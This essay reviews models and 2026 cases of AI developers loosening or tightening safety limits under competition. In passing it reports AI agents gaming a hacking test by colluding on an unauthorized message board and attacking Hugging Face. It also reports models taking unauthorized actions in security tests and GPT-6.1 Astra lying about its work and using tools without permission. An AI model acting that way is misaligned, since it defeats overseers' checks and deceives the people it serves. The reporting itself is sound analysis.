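The model has important gaps. The laboratories choose at the start what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and cannot change it when a rival speeds up or slows down. They also earn nothing from customers along the way, so the model is about limits on pace and cannot be used to judge whether refusals or permission requests drive customers to a rival. The model also does not always fit its own assumptions. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12%, no value of a head start would lead the laboratories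 to spend exactly half their computing power on capability research.

### Competition between firms that use AI

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build products with it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives wrong legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such mistakes rarer.

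The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the business only moves from one agency to another. If there are five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), a dollar saved on accidents is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency as to the industry, according to Tsoy's formulas.

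However, more competition can also reduce safety. When another agency enters the market, each one sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents, which gives it reason to spend less on safety. The provider has reason to spend more, because its safety training benefits every agency that uses the model. Adding an agency can therefore lower the combined level of safety when there are few agencies and raise it when there are many.

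The provider may still spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose safety training costs the provider 60 and is worth 100 to the agencies, but the provider can recover only half of that value through higher fees. It would lose 10 on the training, so it does not do it, although the industry would gain 40. The agencies would gladly share the cost, but each negotiates its own fee, and no single negotiation gets them all to contribute.

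Tsoy's result is a useful counterexample to the claim that competition always weakens safety, but it covers a narrow set of cases. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that the firms using the model bear the cost of its accidents and, most importantly, that spending more on safety does not make the model less useful. This last assumption removes the conflict between safety and usefulness on which the argument that competition weakens safety is based.

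### Why the models disagree

The models disagree largely because they include different kinds of harm. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies lose money when their own chatbots make mistakes, as in the two-developer game with a charge of 5. In Gan's model, laboratories lose nothing from the risk they create unless a catastrophe happens, and each ignores the losses it would cause the others. Both can be true of the same company, which may work hard to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files while spending too little on preventing a disaster.

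*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the race for market dominance keeps the leading AI companies focused on the short term, so they neglect research on unlikely but catastrophic risks, even though such research might be in their long-term interest.

The models also differ in what competition rewards. In the races described by Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan, the first to finish gains the most, so spending time on safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. Tsoy's market has no finish line, and a safer product is cheaper to run. AI companies probably face some of both kinds of competition. A business customer choosing between two coding agents today will care about reliability, but a developer planning next year's training run may care more about whether a rival will finish first.

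Information about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong's model but usually helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's because the timing of decisions differs. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so if they learn that a rival is close, they can only use that to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. A firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and a firm has less reason to cheat if it would be caught.

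The value of one company's restraint is also less certain than Gan's figures suggest. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to move more cautiously should lead rivals to slow down, and can leave every firm better off. In Gan's analysis, rivals also slow down, but not by much. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, how rivals respond depends on expectations, so the same restraint could lead to lasting cooperation or give away a lead.

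None of these models was tested against what AI companies have done. Expert opinion provides some further evidence, though experts may be reasoning from the same theories. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. This is a weaker claim than that competition will make developers abandon their limits.

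In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant had seen similar behavior in the car and chemical industries and expected stronger pressure in AI, because the winner may take the whole market. But another thought that a little coordination could greatly ease the race. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum standards.

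The models are least informative about limits on use that protect strangers, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic misuse, and the laboratories in Gan's model do not choose what their products will refuse. The two-developer game suggests that a developer will keep such a filter if it drives away few customers, or if dropping it would bring a large enough loss through lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation. Anthropic's newer filters are cheap to run and rarely interfere with most customers' work, so even a modest loss from dropping them could be enough to keep them in place. The company has more business to gain by dropping them for biologists and security researchers.

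## Cases in which developers loosened their limits

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing its models if it could not make them safe enough, and one of its founders partly blamed competition. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival was careless. It had also announced that it would loosen some of ChatGPT's restrictions because they made the product less useful.

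These cases appear to fit the argument that competition leads developers to drop limits, but a developer can also drop a limit because it was badly designed or because a better safeguard has made it unnecessary. A change made for those reasons is little evidence for the argument.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

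The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched each level to what a model could do. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, which include misuse filters and protection against theft of the model's weights. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. This was a limit on pace, although some of the required safeguards were limits on use.

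From the start, the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. If a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

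Many people still took the promise as binding, and some Anthropic employees encouraged them to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments.

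Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise. It has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a stricter list for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Protecting a model's weights from hackers working for the most capable governments is now on the industry list. The ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, including the filters, are still on Anthropic's own list.

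Anthropic therefore dropped a limit on how fast it develops AI but kept the limits that its customers run into. Because the change made no product less restricted, it is not evidence that restricted products sell badly.

### Rivals or bad design

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to the policy itself, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

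However, the policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen." Anthropic expected that a pause would weaken its position too much, so it withdrew the promise in advance. This supports the last step of the argument about competition, that developers relax limits to protect their position, but the loss was only a forecast, and customers played no part in it.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a different main reason for it. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that he had pushed for it since February 2025. He describes three problems with the old policy.

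- **Its higher levels were out of reach.** Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.
- **It put pressure on risk assessment.** A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so staff had a strong incentive to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure.
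- **It assumed that tests would give clear answers.** Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy supports the second point. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. The new policy recommends that the industry provide a similar explanation at a higher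 threshold, but does not commit Anthropic to providing one.

Karnofsky's explanation and Kaplan's overlap more than they seem to. Anthropic could not meet the higher levels mainly because it was unwilling to slow down enough, largely because its rivals would not slow down too. Karnofsky allows that a long slowdown might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same. The pressure on risk assessment also came from the damage that pausing alone would do. Only the third problem, unclear tests, would have affected a company with no competitors.

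Karnofsky also doubts that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than show restraint themselves. If he is right, a company that promises to pause alone gives up its lead without slowing the race much. Gan's model of three laboratories implies something similar.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards because the burden was manageable. Anthropic (2026) says that it put them in place alone "at reasonable costs." Karnofsky believes that its models would resist misuse less well if the policy had not required the safeguards. Anthropic's experience fits Christiano's view that competition puts much more pressure on developers to drop safeguards when the safety tax is large.

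Anthropic had also made smaller changes before 2026 that had little obvious connection with rivals. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between rounds of safety tests from three months to six, because the short interval had led teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the security part of the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Previously, the policy had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

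Anthropic said it made the second change because biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from theft. That is plausible, but the company gave this reason just as it needed to meet the standard, and the change made that easier.

### What replaced the promise

The new policy replaces the promise with a requirement to publish two kinds of document. One is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, covering its released models and any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company thinks.

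Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If it does, the report must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

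The other document is a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them but does not treat them as firm commitments. Karnofsky argues that staff work harder toward ambitious but achievable goals, much as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

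| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay until it can |
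| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply when Anthropic's rivals are either far behind or equally careful, so a delay would do it little competitive harm. They don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. They also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

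The third commitment is meant to encourage a race to the top, in which competition spreads safe practices because staff, customers and the public reward them. It requires Anthropic to copy improvements only when doing so is easy.

### The new policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

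Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. But it also lets Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

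Other revisions changed the thresholds. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Since version 3.3, a model meets that threshold only if it can stand in for one of the few specialists such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic said the new wording fit the danger better, but the threshold also seems harder to meet.

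The threshold for automated AI research went through more changes. A company now meets it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

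Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and an unchanged pace would not be a sign of that.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had crossed it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

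The finding did not require Anthropic to pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and closer testing of the company's models and safeguards. Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the equivalent threshold would have required a pause or slowdown.

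Anthropic might therefore have had to act on its old promise less than nine months after withdrawing it, though this is uncertain because the definition had changed in the meantime. Anthropic might also have been slower to announce that it had met the threshold if doing so had forced it to stop, the distortion Karnofsky complained about.

Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals. By April it had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on how its data retention rules affected its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. This was nearly three months early, though finishing early doesn't show that the goal was ambitious.

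Anthropic has also returned to the question of how quickly AI development should proceed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a policy proposal on this, in addition to rules about releasing dangerous models.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. He gives it credit for announcing the change in advance instead of changing the policy on the eve of a dangerous release. But he expects that other developers will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety as a result, and that laboratories will find it harder to cooperate.

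Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never trusted the policy, took its end as confirmation that it was empty.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. He objects to treating every loosening as dishonorable, because companies would then be afraid to correct mistakes. He also says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to change.

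Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which they thought was best.

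They still worried that Anthropic admitting in a report that the risk is too high will alarm the public less than a pause would. They were also concerned that Anthropic writes the reports itself and sets its own goals, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Other companies, they feared, might copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is collective, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

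The critics are right that the change has a downside even if the old policy was a mistake. Trust is one of the five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list, and rivals deciding whether to slow down alongside Anthropic now have more reason to doubt its promises. But the change probably removed less protection than the headlines suggested. Since 2024 the exception had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached the same threshold, so the old promise would have been weakest in the kind of race it seemed designed for.

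### Clauses about rivals at other developers

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (The AI Downside, *AI Safety Frameworks*, 2026). When OpenAI announced this clause, it said it would relax them only after confirming that the risks had really changed. It also said it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

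The reasoning behind the clause is that a filter protects the public much less once a rival releases an equally capable model without one, but inconveniences harmless users as much as before. This has little to do with lost customers. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 100 people a year from getting dangerous help. If 90 of them use the rival's model instead, the filter prevents only 10 cases a year.

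This reasoning is sound for a single company but becomes risky when a whole industry follows it. Once one developer drops its filter, the others can correctly say that their own filters now achieve little, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy took much the same position.

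Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. A model would not meet that definition if criminals could already do the same thing with another company's model. A rival's release could therefore lower Meta's requirements without any announcement, whereas OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce that it is lowering its own.

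These clauses show that developers expect to take their rivals' behavior into account. But the clauses only give permission, and a company may never use it.

### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI loosened limits on ChatGPT in October 2025, and said one reason was that the limits had made the chatbot less useful. Earlier that year, the company had made ChatGPT more cautious in emotional conversations after reports that it had encouraged delusions and self-harm. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI.

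On October 14 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems." He said OpenAI would now relax them in most cases because it had reduced the serious problems and had new tools. He also said ChatGPT would write erotica for age-verified adults starting in December.

Altman's statement is good evidence that a safety limit had removed something users valued, and that the developer gave this as a reason to relax the limit. It is weaker evidence about competition, since Altman did not say that users were leaving or that a rival was gaining.

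The claim about better safeguards also has some support. Later that month OpenAI reported that a recent update had cut undesirable answers in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. If a model handles people in crisis better, its developer can be less cautious with everyone else without protecting people less than before. But OpenAI measured the model against its own standards, and better answers in a test do not necessarily mean less harm to users. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a low rate of bad answers could affect many people.

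In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer, and gave users a wider choice of personalities. But it postponed its planned launch of erotica from December to early 2026, saying it wanted to get better at telling adults from minors. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead. Elon Musk's company xAI had launched a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025. The next month, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was better for the world than for winning the AI race, and he answered that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved toward that market in October but then backed away, so customer demand and a rival's example were not enough to remove the restriction.

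### xAI's image generator

xAI started with weak limits instead of loosening strong ones. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, launched in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting for suggestive pictures, and Musk had long promoted Grok as less censored than other chatbots. Around the end of December, users of his social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs that others had posted.

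The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of the images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated from this sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people in the photographs bore the harm, so demand from users gave xAI no reason to prevent it.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, which gave xAI a reason to tighten its limits. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but did not remove it. On January 14 it said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In the two-developer game, this corresponds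 to raising the penalty for dropping a limit after a developer has already dropped it.

The new limit did not work well at first. Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of the first 55 attempts. The reporters sent the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused. Those three competitors had not matched Grok's permissiveness, even though it had attracted a great deal of use.

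## Cases in which developers kept or tightened their limits

xAI restricted Grok after governments stepped in, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition itself can make developers more careful. He calls this a race to the top. In the second half of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays for the sake of safety. Earlier that year, Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not lift two limits on how the military could use Claude.

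### How a race to the top would work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several ways for good practices to spread. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry. His most concrete example is hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

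In the two-developer game, losing recruits and goodwill would penalize a developer for dropping the limit. A race to the top therefore doesn't require altruism, but the reward for safety has to exceed the profit from dropping the limit.

The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one fits this account. The evidence about hiring is weaker because it comes from Amodei's own experience and because a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

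Amodei admits that the strategy has "a real tension" because the leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worthwhile if Anthropic's own safety standards are too low. Amodei also concedes that a company can raise standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz argues that this weakens the case for leading.

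This tension is greater for limits on the pace of development than for limits on use. Anthropic can show that a misuse filter has few drawbacks and still have the best model. But if it slows development, it gives up some of the lead that makes its rivals take notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They focused on the period from July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report.

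The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two.

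The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He gave the incident as one of two reasons developers had to slow down. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

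OpenAI had already slowed some of its work, as it described on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and was letting each project resume only after a review. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

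These limits applied to OpenAI's pace and to what its agents could do inside the company, so customers did not encounter them. But OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the supply of computing power were fixed, OpenAI would be able to do about 17% less of this work (1 − 1/1.2). Anthropic's newer misuse filters add only about 1% to computing use.

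In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1.

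The two companies therefore held back at about the same time, as Fudenberg and Koh's model allows when firms think the danger is high. But each had its own incidents to deal with, so the episode doesn't show that either responded to the other's restraint.

OpenAI was delaying Astra on August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it launched the model in early September, too soon to test whether developers could sustain such caution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

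Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman also talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company with more customers than it can serve probably loses fewer sales by delaying its next model.

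### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff's Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

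The new model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also more often dishonest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain wanted models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

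OpenAI gave up a more capable model, contrary to what the argument about competition would suggest. However, both faults would have harmed its customers, because an agent that lies about finishing a job or uses services its owner hasn't approved is a worse product. For Dafoe, much of the effort to prevent such faults would not count as "safety," because an agent has to avoid them to perform well. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that a developer will accept a loss to protect people who aren't its customers.

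The loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also limited because OpenAI was releasing models so quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

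OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It was still in the leading group, though the ranking can't show whether OpenAI would have been first without the requirements.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei announced several measures on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. One concerned pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

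| Measure | What it slows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | Training of the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Paused general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse filters improve |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days per model, as an experiment |
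| Moved staff | Work on building models | Indefinitely for dozens of staff, with more than 100 others now being moved |

Anthropic delayed pretraining and paused general release for different reasons, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated the two measures as one. Anthropic delayed pretraining to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted this delay. Anthropic paused general release because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

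The pause in releases results from Anthropic's limits on how the models can be used. In principle, Anthropic could have released the models sooner by setting its filters to block anything remotely suspicious, but this would have blocked many more harmless requests. Waiting for better filters means customers get the models later but should run into fewer mistaken refusals.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

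The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly too low.

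Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Customers could wait six weeks longer for a better Claude even if Anthropic's research hardly slowed. If the forecast is about right, the delay gives the world very little extra time, and Anthropic may lose less of its technical lead than Amodei implies. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model harder to steal.

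The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying less than a quarter of that on its own. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Competition evidently limits how far Anthropic will go alone, but the company has still slowed down somewhat.

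Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead during the pause, an employee would probably expose it. The staff moves look like stronger evidence of a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that they involve several senior leaders.

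Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. It committed to this on its own in September, and the White House Accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, these evaluators could make Anthropic's restraint more useful by letting rivals see it sooner.

On November 30, OpenAI responded to the same public debate with *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Making a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a delay, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether any rival would follow Anthropic's example.

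Critics had given Anthropic a reason to act. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, days after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Amodei presented the measures as proactive, but Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for safety, so such criticism could do it a lot of harm.

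Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is awkward for anyone who thinks investors always punish a safety delay, but one morning's price proves little:

- **The stock was new and volatile.** It had traded for less than two weeks and had already fallen below its offer price, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune.
- **There was other news.** Over the weekend, people in the industry had spread rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown.
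- **Investors may have liked something else in the essay.** Amodei also proposed rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors could have taken the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead.

Nobody knows how the shares would have moved without the delay. Any loss of customers would also take months to appear, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so it had the money to wait.

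### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to lift two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic allowed many military uses, including on classified networks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and use in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that AI was not reliable enough for weapons that attack without human involvement and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democratic values.

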